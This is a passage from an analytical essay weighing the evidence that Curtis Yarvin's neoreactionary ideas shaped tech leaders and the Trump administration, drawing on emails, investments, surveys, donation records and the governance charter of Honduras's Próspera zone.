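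These writings don't show how many people believe them. E/acc has no membership rolls or agreed creed, and someone who put the label on a profile in 2023 may have read only a few jokes. Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence of shared belief, as is appearing in the same anthology. The Cave Complex anthology prints work by Yarvin and Land alongside Thiel's 2009 essay, but it also includes an essay by Scott Alexander. To show that neoreactionary doctrine shaped what powerful people did, critics need evidence that those people read it, funded it or hired others who believed it.

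## Personal and financial links to neoreaction

Some powerful people read Curtis Yarvin, and some of them gave him money. Kofman's (2025) *El complot neorreaccionario de Curtis Yarvin*, the Spanish edition of her profile for The New Yorker, reports that Peter Thiel and Balaji Srinivasan, then a partner at Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, befriended Yarvin after reading his blog. How the reading affected them is much harder to establish. Critics often cite investments, letters, quotations and shared opinions as if each proved the same thing, though some prove very little.

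### Money

In 2013 Yarvin launched a company called Tlon to develop Urbit, a computer network whose users would control their own data. The Washington Post's *Curtis Yarvin helped inspire DOGE. Now he scorns it* (Jamison and Dwoskin, May 2025) reports that Thiel's firm Founders Fund put $250,000 into Tlon, a figure that came from Yarvin. Founders Fund declined to comment, but Tlon's chief executive had already named it as a backer in 2017, according to Reason's *Wait, Wasn't Peter Thiel a Libertarian?* Andreessen's firm also invested.

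These investors were willing to back Yarvin, but their investments don't show that they wanted his form of government. Urbit partly reflected his politics, since users own "planets", "stars" or "galaxies" in a fixed hierarchy and Yarvin at first named himself its prince. But it also promised freedom from spies, censors and monopolies, which would appeal to many people who don't want a monarchy. Treating a stake in Tlon as proof of neoreactionary belief would also mean attributing that belief to Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, who was a founding engineer of Skype and is one of the main private funders of AI safety work.

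Thiel spent far more on JD Vance. Kofman puts his support for Vance's 2022 Senate campaign at $15 million, a record for a congressional candidate. In WBUR's *JD Vance and the rise of the 'New Right'* (2024), Durán recounts how Vance heard Thiel speak at Yale Law School in 2011, emailed him, went to work for Mithril Capital, an investment firm Thiel had co-founded, and later started his own firm with help from Thiel and Andreessen.

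Durán concluded that Vance is "largely the creation of Peter Thiel". Ian Ward, a Politico reporter on the same programme, agreed that Vance owed Thiel a great deal politically, but thought Thiel was only one of several thinkers Vance drew on, some of whom contradict one another. Durán answered that a billionaire who stays beside a politician for ten years is "pretty much the boss". That seems too simple, given that Thiel was complaining in 2025 that Vance was too close to the Pope. The money ties Vance directly to Thiel and only indirectly to Yarvin.

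### Private contact

Thiel's emails are better evidence of what he thought of Yarvin. In 2014 messages that Kofman read, Thiel asked Yarvin how dangerous it was that people might link the two of them, then reassured himself that anyone alleging such links sounded crazy. Before a book tour that year, he asked how to handle questions about bringing more women into technology. Yarvin recommended asking the journalist what she would do about it, a trick from pick-up artists.

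These emails show a friendship, a shared contempt for reporters and a wish to keep the connection quiet. The advice is about interviews, and Thiel does not endorse a state run by shareholders in any of the messages Kofman describes. BuzzFeed News published emails in which Yarvin told Milo Yiannopoulos, an editor at the right-wing site Breitbart, that he had been "coaching Thiel" and that Thiel was "fully enlightened". But this bigger claim was a boast to a third party, and it made Yarvin look important.

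When a writer for The Baffler wrote about the connection, Thiel told The New York Times that it was "full-on conspiracy theory" and that nobody was "sitting around plotting the future". The writer pointed out that Thiel had not denied any specific claim. His answer looks evasive given the 2014 email, in which he had already observed how useful it was that talk of his links sounded mad.

Thiel's interest in opponents of democracy went beyond Yarvin. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a German economist who argues that monarchy protects liberty better than democracy, told Kofman that Thiel invited him to present his ideas at a small gathering in Thiel's house, where he met Yarvin. In letters that the Mises Institute published, Hoppe dates the gathering to about a year before Trump's first term.

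The most damaging email is one Srinivasan sent Yarvin in 2013, after the news site TechCrunch wrote about neoreactionaries in Silicon Valley. He suggested that it might be interesting to "sic the Dark Enlightenment audience on a single vulnerable hostile reporter". The readers would publish the reporter's private details and send hostile material to advertisers and friends, according to a New York Times passage reproduced by Boing Boing (2021). The proposal concerns conduct as well as doctrine, because its purpose was to frighten a journalist into silence. However, a single emailed proposal does not amount to the organised pattern that Glasius's definition requires.

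Yarvin's contact with Vance looks slight by comparison. Kofman says Thiel introduced them in 2015. In January 2025 Yarvin told Politico that he had run into Vance once since the election, at a party, where Vance said, "Yarvin, you reactionary fascist." The Nerd Reich's *J.D. Vance calls Curtis Yarvin a 'reactionary fascist'* quotes the exchange, including Yarvin's view that Vance didn't mean it in a bad way or a good way. The joke suggests that Vance knew what Yarvin stood for and did not mind being seen with him.

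Yarvin wrote in 2024 that he had "barely even met" Vance. His claims and denials of closeness are both weak evidence, since he advertised his ties to Thiel when they raised his standing and played down his ties to Vance when they might have lost Vance votes. Danielle Allen, a Harvard political philosopher who debated Yarvin, told Jamison and Dwoskin that she was not sure he was "a reliable witness to his own views".

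### Quotation in public

Critics rely most on remarks Vance made on a podcast in 2021, while running for the Senate. Shortened quotations skip from "There's this guy, Curtis Yarvin" to a plan for defying the courts. In WBUR's longer extract, Vance first says he is sympathetic to the idea of eliminating the administrative state. He then offers "another option", which is to seize the administrative state "for our own purposes". He says Trump should fire every mid-level bureaucrat, appoint "our people", and, if the courts object, challenge the chief justice to enforce his own ruling.

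The extract doesn't make clear how much of this Vance credited to Yarvin. The Independent's *Commentator who reportedly influenced JD Vance’s politics calls Trump admin a ‘failure’* reports that Vance also called Yarvin "too pessimistic" on the same podcast. Advising a president to disregard court rulings means advising him to disable accountability, which is equally authoritarian whether Vance got the idea from Yarvin or thought of it himself.

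Kofman reports that Andreessen has called Yarvin a "good friend" and cited him on the need for someone to take charge of an out-of-control bureaucracy. She also quotes Andrew Kloster, the top lawyer at the federal government's personnel office, who said that replacing civil servants could help Trump defeat "the Cathedral". That is Yarvin's name for the press and universities, which he believes enforce a single progressive orthodoxy without anyone directing them. Using Yarvin's term is stronger evidence of his influence than general agreement with him, because the speaker must have got it from him, directly or indirectly. But people can pick up a phrase without accepting the theory behind it, as millions did with "red pill", which Yarvin also brought into politics.

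### When only the ideas match

The weakest arguments start from a resemblance between Yarvin's writing and the government's actions. Brock's *How Silicon Valley’s Corrupted Libertarianism Is Dismantling American Democracy* links Hoppe, through Yarvin and Thiel, to DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in 2025. The Nerd Reich's *Curtis Yarvin Fears His Authoritarian Fantasy Is Flopping* (2025) describes the team's mass dismissals as "straight out of Yarvin's playbook".

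The newsletter writer Max Read objected in January 2025 that Yarvin's main themes are old. American conservatives have complained about bureaucracy, liberal universities and weak presidents for forty years, so almost anything a Republican president does will resemble something in Yarvin's large body of writing. Durán unintentionally gave an example of this overlap on WBUR. Asked about Ward's doubts, he replied that there was a plan, Project 2025, from the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation. If Heritage had its own plan to dismiss officials, the dismissals alone cannot show that anyone was following Yarvin.

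A close match between Yarvin's proposals and Trump's doesn't prove that Yarvin influenced him. In February 2024 Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, said publicly that Gaza's waterfront property could be very valuable. That April, Yarvin proposed removing the Palestinians from Gaza and rebuilding it as a luxury resort, with Kushner as the developer. Trump made an almost identical proposal in February 2025, and Kofman includes the similarity among the reasons people imagine Yarvin influencing the president. But Trump could have got the idea directly from Kushner, and Yarvin may well have got it from Kushner too.

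Yarvin also suggested in 2022 that a re-elected Trump should put Musk in charge of the executive branch. Musk later got a role in Trump's administration, but his enormous spending on the 2024 campaign explains that more easily than Yarvin's blog post does. Yarvin says he and Musk have never met.

### Two books

Durán's *The Nerd Reich* (2026) and Slobodian and Tarnoff's *Muskism* (2026) differ greatly in how much their arguments depend on personal links to neoreaction. In *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'* (Hendrix, 2026), Durán says his book is about "a cult of apocalyptic billionaires" who believe they are destined to end democracy, using cryptocurrency and AI. He tells much of the story in their own words, taken from manifestos and six-hour podcasts.

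This method works well for establishing what Thiel has believed, but less well for showing that several billionaires share a common purpose, as the word "cult" implies. Barrett observes that the book is marketed as a study of Silicon Valley but is mostly about Thiel. He also thinks Durán spends far too long on *The Sovereign Individual*, a book Thiel took seriously, in which two investment newsletter writers predicted the collapse of the welfare state. Durán emphasises Thiel's longing to escape politics, but Barrett notes that Thiel still spends millions on it, including on a campaign against a proposed California tax on billionaires.

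*Muskism* describes a system more than a set of beliefs. Slobodian and Tarnoff compare Musk with Henry Ford, whose factories helped shape twentieth-century life by offering workers rising wages and cheap goods. Musk's equivalent is a promise of self-reliance through his own systems. Barrett considers the comparison with Ford the book's most valuable insight. Ford was also a notorious antisemite whom Hitler admired, but his factories changed how millions of people lived far more than his opinions did.

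The argument of *Muskism* would hold even if Musk had never heard of Yarvin. An army that relies on Musk's satellites is exposed to his decisions regardless of what he reads. This makes the book's case stronger than Durán's on the test of effect, though dependence on a supplier does not by itself show that the supplier abuses that dependence or that the customer cannot switch.

Barrett asks whether anyone needs more books on the philosophies of Musk and Thiel, which journalists have already covered at length, and decides that the men's power justifies the attention. That is reasonable, but their power is also a reason to study what they control at least as closely as what they read.

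### Reading without agreeing

Defenders of Thiel's circle say much of this is guilt by association. Thiel's associates told Reason magazine that he does not consider himself neoreactionary. Patri Friedman, who founded an institute for floating cities with Thiel's money, said people in the group enjoy transgressive ideas and find value in parts of an argument without sharing its goals.

Reason gives an example of how indirect a personal link can be. Yarvin gave Michael Anton, a former Trump official, a self-published book by a far-right writer who calls himself Bronze Age Pervert, and Anton reviewed it respectfully. Thiel is therefore two steps removed from the book, and Reason rightly says this does not mean he shares its ideas.

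The objection rules out most evidence about parties and reading lists. It is less convincing about Thiel and Yarvin, because Thiel chose the association, kept it up for years and worried that it would become known. He may not have agreed with Yarvin about everything, but he befriended and financed him, so he evidently did not find Yarvin's advocacy of absolute rule disqualifying.

Another objection is that Thiel and Yarvin are friends, but the influence runs from Thiel to Yarvin. Read suspects that Thiel already had "a will to power" and that Yarvin merely provides intellectual cover for it. The dates give this some support. Thiel published "The Straussian Moment" in 2004, three years before Yarvin started his blog. In that essay, he drew on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who defended dictatorship, and regretted that America's "constitutional machinery" prevented a direct path forward. Kofman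 herself said, in The New Yorker's *The Man Who Thinks Trump Should Be King* (2025), that Yarvin's influence on the right may be impossible to overstate, but that he gets many of his ideas from talking to powerful people.

Self-interest could also explain Yarvin's appeal. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* argues that he gave technology investors a "permission structure", meaning reasons to do what they might otherwise have hesitated to do. If professors and officials are only protecting their own power, an AI company can dismiss their case for regulation without answering it. Such an excuse may still have consequences. Joshua Tait, a historian of conservatism, told Jamison and Dwoskin that DOGE would probably have existed without Yarvin, but that Yarvin had spent years "creating a justifying framework for it".

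### Yarvin's verdict and the missing decision

Yarvin is unhappy with the second Trump administration. In spring 2025 he compared DOGE to chimpanzees trying to perform Wagner. By October, in a post that Boing Boing (2025) quotes, he was writing that the second Trump revolution "is failing because it deserves to fail" and that he had to think about fleeing the country. On December 27 he called the administration "a tragedy". The Independent reports that he faulted it for stopping its offensive and settling into a marriage with the permanent government instead of consolidating power.

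Fear of reprisals gives Yarvin a motive to distance himself from the administration, but if he were trying to look harmless, he probably wouldn't complain that it had left too much of democracy standing. His objections to particular policies are stronger evidence that the distance is real. He wanted to win scientists over with more money and simpler grants, while the administration froze their funding and dismissed many of them. He also thought arresting foreign students for their political views would backfire. On these matters the government either did not hear his advice or ignored it. He plainly does not direct events, but he may still have inspired some of the people who do.

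To demonstrate influence, critics would need to trace a decision to a text. They would have to show that the decision-maker had read the passage beforehand, that it recommended something others were not already urging, and that a memo, message or witness gave it as a reason. Thiel's investment in Tlon comes fairly close, since Yarvin's blog led to their friendship, which preceded the money, but that was a decision about a software company. Vance named Yarvin as a candidate in 2021, when Vance had no power to dismiss anyone.

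The closest link in government is at DOGE. An anonymous DOGE adviser told Jamison and Dwoskin that "everyone in policymaking roles has read Yarvin" and that the team used his theory to "empower people on the ground". This direct testimony is stronger evidence than any resemblance to his ideas. But the adviser did not connect any particular order or dismissal to Yarvin's writing, and the same report includes a denial that the leaders had sat down and decided to carry out his ideas.

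*Reactionary Bricolage* (Rosenberg 2026), a scholarly study of Yarvin's thought, assumes that Yarvin has influenced powerful figures in the administration. The public evidence supports only the weaker claim that some officials had read him and found encouragement for work they were already doing. No known government decision can be traced to his influence, though a dated memo or a named witness from DOGE could change that.

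## Surveys and donation records

The emails and manifestos of a few famous men cannot show how many founders, investors and programmers agree with them. Researchers have used questionnaires, tweets, votes and donation records to find out. Most of this evidence measures which party people support or how much regulation they want, and very little measures whether they think the governed should be able to remove their rulers, which is the question behind the test of doctrine.

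### Founders in 2017

*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports the most detailed survey of technology founders, conducted in the last week of February 2017, a month after Trump first took office. The researchers approached 4,245 founders and chief executives chosen at random from Crunchbase, a technology industry database. They received 691 replies, a response rate of 16%, and analysed only those from US citizens and residents. In the same week they put the same questions to 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public. The paper appeared in a political science journal in 2019.

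The founders were solidly Democratic. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton and 9% Trump. On most issues they were as liberal as Democratic donors: 82% wanted universal health care even if it meant higher taxes, 83% favoured raising taxes on people making more than $1 million a year, and 96% supported same-sex marriage.

The founders broke with other Democrats over regulation. Some 82% thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to lose influence, a view that only 18% of Democratic donors shared. Offered four combinations of policy, 62% of founders chose light regulation of business together with taxes on the wealthy to fund social programmes, compared with only 36% of ordinary Democrats and 21% of Republican donors. In Gelfand's interview *The Rise of the ‘Liberaltarian’* (2020), Malhotra sums up the founders' approach as letting markets operate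 and redistributing the income afterwards.

Few of the founders surveyed were libertarians in Thiel's sense. Of the founders, 23.5% agreed that they would like to live in a society where government provided only defence and police, compared with 68% of Republican donors.

Broockman and colleagues tested whether founders oppose regulation because it costs them money. They asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93% approved of Uber's pricing and 96% approved of the florists', though they had nothing to gain from expensive flowers. Most of the public thought the florists' pricing was unfair. Many founders seem to believe in free pricing as a principle, though self-interest probably still plays a part, as Broockman told Gelfand.

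Founders also scored very low on the survey's authoritarianism scale. But this scale, which comes from psychology, is based on views about child-rearing. It predicts attitudes to abortion and gay rights fairly well and does not cover elections, courts or a free press.

These results describe the industry before its leaders' turn to the right. Malhotra suspected in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023) that technology elites had since become more conservative on other subjects, after disputes over Covid restrictions, racial equity and free speech, and as the Biden administration sued Google over competition. He said he had no survey evidence for this.

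The survey is also limited as evidence about the people critics worry about most. Most respondents were millionaires whose companies had raised venture capital, but few can have been nearly as rich as Thiel or Musk. A random sample of several hundred founders might include no billionaires, and billionaires' opinions can't be reliably inferred from the average founder's.

### The hundred richest

Billionaires rarely answer surveys. For *A class for itself?*, Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) approached everyone on Forbes's 2017 list of the hundred richest people in technology and got one interview. They instead analyzed tweets from the 30 people on the list who had verified English-language Twitter accounts, comparing 49,790 of these tweets with the same number from a random sample of American users.

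The study found words from a list associated with democracy in 2.7% of the rich group's tweets and 1.4% of the ordinary users'. It also measured how often words about democracy, power and money occurred together. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between democracy and money was 0.05 among ordinary users and 0.01 among the rich. Brockmann and colleagues conclude that the technology elite denies a link between money and democracy that ordinary people can see, and that its relationship to democracy is "contradictory". They also describe the group as "relatively supportive of democratic society".

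The data give little support to either conclusion. The list of democracy words included "popular" and anything beginning with "conferenc" or "convention", so a tweet about a popular app or a sales conference would count as mentioning democracy. This may explain why the rich seemed to mention democracy twice as often, and why company names such as Airbnb and Tesla appeared so often in those tweets.

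The supposed contradiction also rests on a mistake. The study argues that since power correlates with money (0.21) and with democracy (0.11), money should correlate with democracy too. That inference holds only when the correlations are strong. With values this low, the correlation between money and democracy could be anything from about −0.95 to 0.99. The study is a reasonable guide to how these people present themselves, which is cheerfully and with frequent talk of achievement, but it can't show whether they would give up elections.

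### Developers and their bosses

*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher 2025) reports a more recent survey of 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area, which a polling firm conducted by smartphone in mid-2024. About 52% called themselves left-leaning or liberal, 22% centrist and 14% right-leaning or conservative, while 12% would not say. The sample was not representative, and Miklian and Hoelscher present the results as exploratory.

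The developers did not think of their work as politically neutral. Most (78%) agreed that technology can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals such as civil liberties and fair elections, and 64% agreed that it could strengthen democratic participation. A larger share (81%) said the personal beliefs of the chief executive or founder influenced their products "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Liberals (79%) and conservatives (74%) gave these answers at similar rates, although only about 59 of the 421 respondents (14%) were conservative.

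That 81% measures what employees believe about their bosses, not the products themselves. If the employees are right, though, a company's products would follow the views of one person at the top, so the liberal majority among developers is less reassuring than it seems. Critics would then be right to focus on a handful of executives.

Another survey question, relevant to the test of conduct, asked developers what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to watch citizens. About 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or take the matter higher. The example is broad, since a company could have innocent reasons for wanting such a feature, and people often act differently from how they say they would in imaginary situations. Still, Buterin argued that rulers have always depended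 on people who could refuse, and if one developer in four objects, an employer can give the task to someone else.

Miklian and Hoelscher report that more than half of the self-described centrists were neutral or unsure about whether technology influences democracy, compared with fewer than a fifth of those on the left or right. They suggest that some of these centrists may be accelerationists or supporters of the network state who call themselves non-partisan while holding "radical authoritarian and anti-democracy worldviews". The network state is a plan for online communities that acquire land and seek recognition as countries. The suggestion would help the critics' case, but it is a guess, and there were only about 93 centrists. Being unsure is also an odd sign of radicalism, because someone with a worked-out plan to replace democracy would presumably have a view on technology's influence.

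Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling, two Swedish researchers, compared technology workers with employees in every other American industry. Selling summarises the results in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech*. Only arts and entertainment workers were more liberal than tech workers, and no industry's employees were more hostile to the establishment, by which Selling means mainstream media, the two-party system and well-known politicians. The gap between leaders and employees in tech was the fourth largest among eighteen sectors.

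The institute's press release, *Why AI is so alert to racism*, stresses that the bosses are "significantly more conservative" than their employees. Selling says in the interview that these bosses are less conservative than those in other industries. The gap between bosses and employees is wide mainly because the employees are so far to the left.

The evidence suggests that these workers' hostility to the establishment mostly took a left-wing form rather than that of Yarvin, who also despises the press and the parties. Jacobin's *Tech Workers for Bernie* (2020) reports that in the 2020 Democratic primary, Californian employees of companies such as Google, Amazon and Tesla favoured Bernie Sanders over any other candidate, although he promised to rein in their employers. This hostility may also be specific to America. *Let that sink in*, which uses large European and international surveys, found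 that technology workers elsewhere share the Americans' cultural liberalism but not their distrust of the establishment. Be'ery and Epstein (2025), in *The high-tech elite?*, likewise found European technology workers liberal, though neither uniform in their views nor completely distinct from everyone else.

Voting results also suggest that tech workers did not shift to Trump en masse. In November 2024 Santa Clara County, which contains most of Silicon Valley, chose Kamala Harris over Trump by 68% to 28%, as Riccardi reports in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (2025). The county moved eight points towards Trump, the same as California as a whole. Many people in the county don't work in technology, but a mass shift among those who do should have moved the county more than the state.

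### Who gives, and how much

Donation records are better than surveys in one respect, because donors spend their own money and US law requires disclosure of much of it. In 2024 employees of Meta, Alphabet and Apple overwhelmingly backed Democrats, according to the Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics*. Weeks after the election, the chief executives of all three companies stood near Trump at his inauguration.

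Even among the rich, the turn to Trump was far from universal. In September 2024 The New York Review of Books called Trumpism "a minority tendency within the tech patriciate" and noted that eight of Joe Biden's twenty largest contributors had come from Silicon Valley. More leaders moved after that. *Terms of Engagement*, from Harvard's Ash Center, counts Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg among those who had drifted away from the Democrats by the start of Trump's second term.

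Counting dollars instead of people gives a different result because of Elon Musk. His 2024 contributions totaled $291.5 million, the most of any donor, according to a list by the research group OpenSecrets reproduced in Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election*. An individual could then give a federal candidate at most $3,300 per election, so matching him would take about 88,000 engineers, each giving the maximum once.

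Musk was also unusual among the largest Republican donors. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk tops list of 2024 donors* lists a banking heir, a casino owner, a couple who sell shipping supplies and a hedge fund manager after him. Only two of the ten largest donors were solidly Democratic. One of them, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made his fortune in technology and is one of the main funders of AI safety work.

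In 2025 Musk quarrelled with Trump and said he would spend less on politics. The pause lasted two months, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Said He'd Stop Political Spending*. By May 2026 he had given $85 million towards that year's midterm elections, according to a New York Times figure cited by the Latin Times. George Soros, who gives to Democrats, had disclosed $102.9 million. Andreessen's venture capital firm and its two founders had given more than $115 million, including $25 million from the founders to a super PAC that supports lighter rules for AI. Fortune reported in June that Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, had given $45 million to a group that supports Trump.

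Billionaires as a class lean heavily Republican. According to *Money usually wins elections* (Lake, 2026), the progressive campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness calculated that billionaires had put more than $433 million into the midterms by March 1, and that about 79% of the money from the fifty biggest-spending families went to the Republican side. But these figures cover every industry and stop eight months before the vote. There seems to be no published breakdown of technology employees' donations in 2026, so nobody can yet say whether the gap between them and their bosses has widened.

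Donations also reveal little about motive. Riccardi notes that Zuckerberg gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund some months after Trump threatened to imprison him. A donation made after such a threat may reflect fear rather than belief, and it is more troubling as evidence about the president than about the donor.

### Three different positions

Voting Republican, opposing regulation and rejecting democracy are separate positions, though critics often treat them as one. Founders surveyed in 2017 had overwhelmingly voted for Clinton but opposed regulation almost as strongly as Republican donors did, and the pattern held even among founders who called themselves Democrats. Musk, the largest Republican donor, has backed a deliberate slowdown in AI. Yarvin rejects democracy outright and thinks a Republican administration has failed.

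Malhotra applies Hirschman's concepts of voice and exit to an industry's relationship with its political party. Switching from the Democrats to the Republicans is exit in this sense, and democracy depends on people being free to do it. Yarvin uses "exit" to mean leaving a country because its residents have no vote.

Andreessen's own account of his switch fits this more ordinary kind of exit. He has said that he left a meeting at Biden's White House convinced he was "no longer dealing with rational people", and that he and his companions agreed in the car park that they were for Trump. The Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* quotes the story but says it leaves out too much, including Andreessen's expressed admiration for Yarvin. That is a fair point, but founders already disliked regulation in 2017, when hardly any of them supported Trump. A Democratic administration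 that regulated them more would probably have lost some of them even without Yarvin's writing.

A better argument for connecting Republican votes with the rejection of democracy is that Trump tried to overturn his defeat in the 2020 election, so supporting him in 2024 was not like supporting Mitt Romney in 2012. Anyone who gave him money knew about the attempt and did not find it disqualifying. These donors tolerated an attack on an election, which is serious, but their donations don't show that they wanted to abolish elections. Some 77 million people voted for him, for many different reasons.

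Only a direct question could separate these attitudes, and no published survey of technology founders or investors appears to have asked one. Miklian and Hoelscher asked developers whether technology harms democracy, but not whether they want democracy. None of these surveys identifies supporters of e/acc, a movement that did not exist in 2017. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries for decades whether it would be good to have a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections. There is currently no basis for estimating what percentage of founders and investors share Yarvin's opinion, but asking a few hundred of them that question would give a rough idea.

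### Billionaires and democratic decline

The economist Wim Naudé tries to show harm to democracy without relying on opinions. *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs*, his 2025 discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, reports a "strong correlation" between inequality, the rise of technology billionaires and the erosion of democracy. The share of the world's billionaires whose money comes from technology rose from 3% in 2001 to over 13% in 2024. The average democracy score of the ten countries with the most billionaires fell over the past decade, as the total number of billionaires grew.

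The paper's main evidence for this is a chart of the two trends. It includes no regression or test of whether the relationship could be a coincidence. Two quantities that each move steadily in one direction will appear related, whatever drives them. For example, smartphone ownership also rose while democracy scores fell, so a chart of those two trends would show a similar relationship.

Another problem is that Naudé weights each country's score by population. India and China together hold about three-quarters of the ten countries' people, while the United States holds roughly 9%. The resulting line is supposed to illustrate what Western technology fortunes do to democracy, but it mostly reflects changes in India and China.

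Comparing the ten countries one by one also gives little support for a link between billionaires and democratic decline. Germany, with 132 billionaires, and Canada, with 67, remain stable democracies in Naudé's table. India's democracy has eroded severely, yet India has about one-eleventh as many billionaires per head as Germany. China was a dictatorship long before it had any billionaires. The number of rich people in Hong Kong does little to explain the collapse of its freedoms after Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020.

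Naudé argues that Germany and Canada are exceptions because their billionaires' fortunes are older and come more from industry, finance and retail, whereas digital wealth gives its owners better tools of control. This may be true, but he came to this explanation after seeing the exceptions, and the table counts all billionaires without separating those in technology.

The erosion of democracy could also be increasing the number of billionaires, or something else could be causing both. Naudé himself argues that the erosion helps billionaires multiply, so the two would rise together even if the erosion had begun for unrelated reasons. He also blames slow economic growth since the 1970s for strengthening oligarchs, and cites research in which inequality makes resentful voters choose leaders who weaken democracy. If that research is right, technology billionaires might be a symptom of inequality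 and do no special damage of their own.

A proper test would count technology billionaires in each country every year, check whether their numbers rose before democracy declined, and compare countries with similar growth and inequality. Even a positive result would not show how the billionaires had damaged democracy. Naudé suggests lobbying, surveillance and control of what people read, and each of these needs evidence about particular companies and governments.

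## Private cities and network states in practice

An American company runs much of Próspera, a small zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. A public charter sets out who makes the zone's rules and how many votes each group has. That charter, and the lawsuit that followed when Honduras repealed the law behind it, are better evidence of the project's conduct and effects than anything its backers have written. The backers include Pronomos Capital, a fund that Patri Friedman runs with money from Thiel and Andreessen.

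### Exit and voice

People who want private cities usually appeal to exit, meaning the option to leave, which Albert Hirschman contrasted with voice, meaning complaint or protest, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He applied both ideas to firms and governments. When people leave a badly managed organization, it loses income, but their departure doesn't show its managers what went wrong. People can explain the problem by complaining, but this takes effort and managers can easily ignore them.

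Hirschman worried that exit could weaken voice. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways gave poor service even though lorries competed with them for long-distance freight. The customers who cared most about quality, and were most likely to complain, had switched to lorries, and the state covered the railways' losses. Similarly, if a country's richest and best-connected people move their business into a private city with its own courts, they could have less reason to demand better courts for everyone else.

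### Charter cities, company zones and network states

Plans for private cities and network states differ in who would govern and for whose benefit, but critics often treat them as the same. Hendrix mentioned the network state and Próspera together as "wild ideas for cities" when introducing Durán to a New York audience in September 2026.

Paul Romer, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize, proposed charter cities in 2009 as a remedy for poverty. A poor country would set aside empty land, and a trusted foreign government would help run a new city there under better laws. The city would be open to anyone who chose to move there. Opponents had some reason to call this colonialism, since the foreign officials would answer to voters abroad. Still, Romer wanted a government to guarantee the rules and planned no role for shareholders.

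Honduras tried a version of the idea in 2011. Charter Cities' *Honduras Update Dec 2011* (2011) names Romer as chair of a Transparency Commission, whose other first members included a former Singaporean general and the head of a development think tank. Romer left in September 2012, after the government signed an agreement with private developers without telling the commission. The Honduran Supreme Court struck down the law behind the project a month later.

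In a company-run zone, the developer takes over much of the role Romer gave to a foreign government. It helps write the rules, provides services and profits from fees and rising land values.

Balaji Srinivasan's plan, which he set out in *The Network State* (2022), has seven steps:

1. Found an online community with larger ambitions.
2. Organise the members so that they can act together.
3. Build trust through meetings in person, and an internal economy with cryptocurrency.
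4. Raise money from members to buy homes, and eventually whole towns.
5. Connect these scattered places into one network.
6. Publish a continuous census of members, income and property on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.
7. Win diplomatic recognition from an existing state.

Srinivasan expects each network state to have a recognised founder, whom members accept by joining and reject by leaving. Nobody has completed the seventh and last step of his plan, which is to gain diplomatic recognition. Próspera, by contrast, had a state's permission and land before it had a community.

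### The law behind Próspera

After the defeat in court, the Honduran Congress dismissed four of the judges who had voted against the 2011 law and tried again. Astral Codex Ten's *Prospectus On Próspera*, which is broadly sympathetic to the project, describes the new court as "packed-with-government-supporters" and notes that 78% of Congress backed the second law. Constitutional amendments had to pass in two successive annual sessions. Congress voted on 24 January and 20 March 2013, which fell in different sessions, so the safeguard delayed the change by only 55 days.

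The result was a type of zone known by its Spanish initials, ZEDE. Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), the company's main pleading against Honduras, describes how these zones worked. A ZEDE could have its own courts, taxes and regulations. Honduras kept control of defence, foreign affairs, elections and passports, its criminal code still applied, and 12% of the zone's tax revenue went to national and municipal purposes.

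A committee of 21 people, known as CAMP, supervised the zones. The president and Congress chose the first members, but the committee then filled its own vacancies. According to *A Private Government in Honduras Moves Forward*, the last public information listed nine US citizens and only four Hondurans as members. CAMP could veto a zone's laws and appointed the zone's chief executive, the Technical Secretary, who had to be Honduran.

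A new zone needed a two-thirds vote in Congress and a local referendum if the area was populated, but neither if it had fewer people than the rural average. Próspera began this way in December 2017, under President Juan Orlando Hernández, whom an American jury later convicted of drug trafficking and Trump pardoned in 2025.

### Who can outvote whom

Próspera ZEDE's *Amended and Restated Charter & Bylaws*, which CAMP approved in September 2019, creates a council of nine:

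| Seats | Who chooses at first | Who chooses later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Technical Secretary) | The company nominates, CAMP approves | Residents nominate once the zone is denser than rural Honduras, CAMP approves |
| 4 | The company | The company |
| 2 | Landowners | Residents, once the zone has more than 6,000 people per square kilometre |
| 2 | Residents | Residents |

Any new rule needs six of the nine votes. The company's four appointees and the landowners' two representatives can therefore pass one even if every member elected by the residents opposes it.

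Until August 2025, landowners had one vote for each square metre they owned. Honduras Próspera Inc. says that it and its affiliates had brought 1,006 acres into the zone by January 2022. Someone who owned all of that land would have had about 4.1 million votes, while a family with a small plot might have had 200. Since August 2025, the council has been able to set the rules for landowner voting and decide whether landowners vote at all.

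If the zone becomes a dense city, residents will choose five of the nine members. Those five could suspend the Technical Secretary, but they would need the vote of at least one company appointee to pass or repeal a rule. The company keeps this veto whatever the zone's size.

The six-vote threshold also protects the company's income, because it applies to ending the contract under which a company subsidiary provides most public services. Such a contract can last up to 50 years. The charter does not treat a company appointee's shares in the company as a conflict of interest if the shareholding is disclosed or publicly known.

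Residents may repeal rules by referendum, but only after the population passes 10,000. Repealing an older rule then takes two-thirds of all votes that could be cast, so a repeal would fail if 60% of voters turned out, even if all of them supported it.

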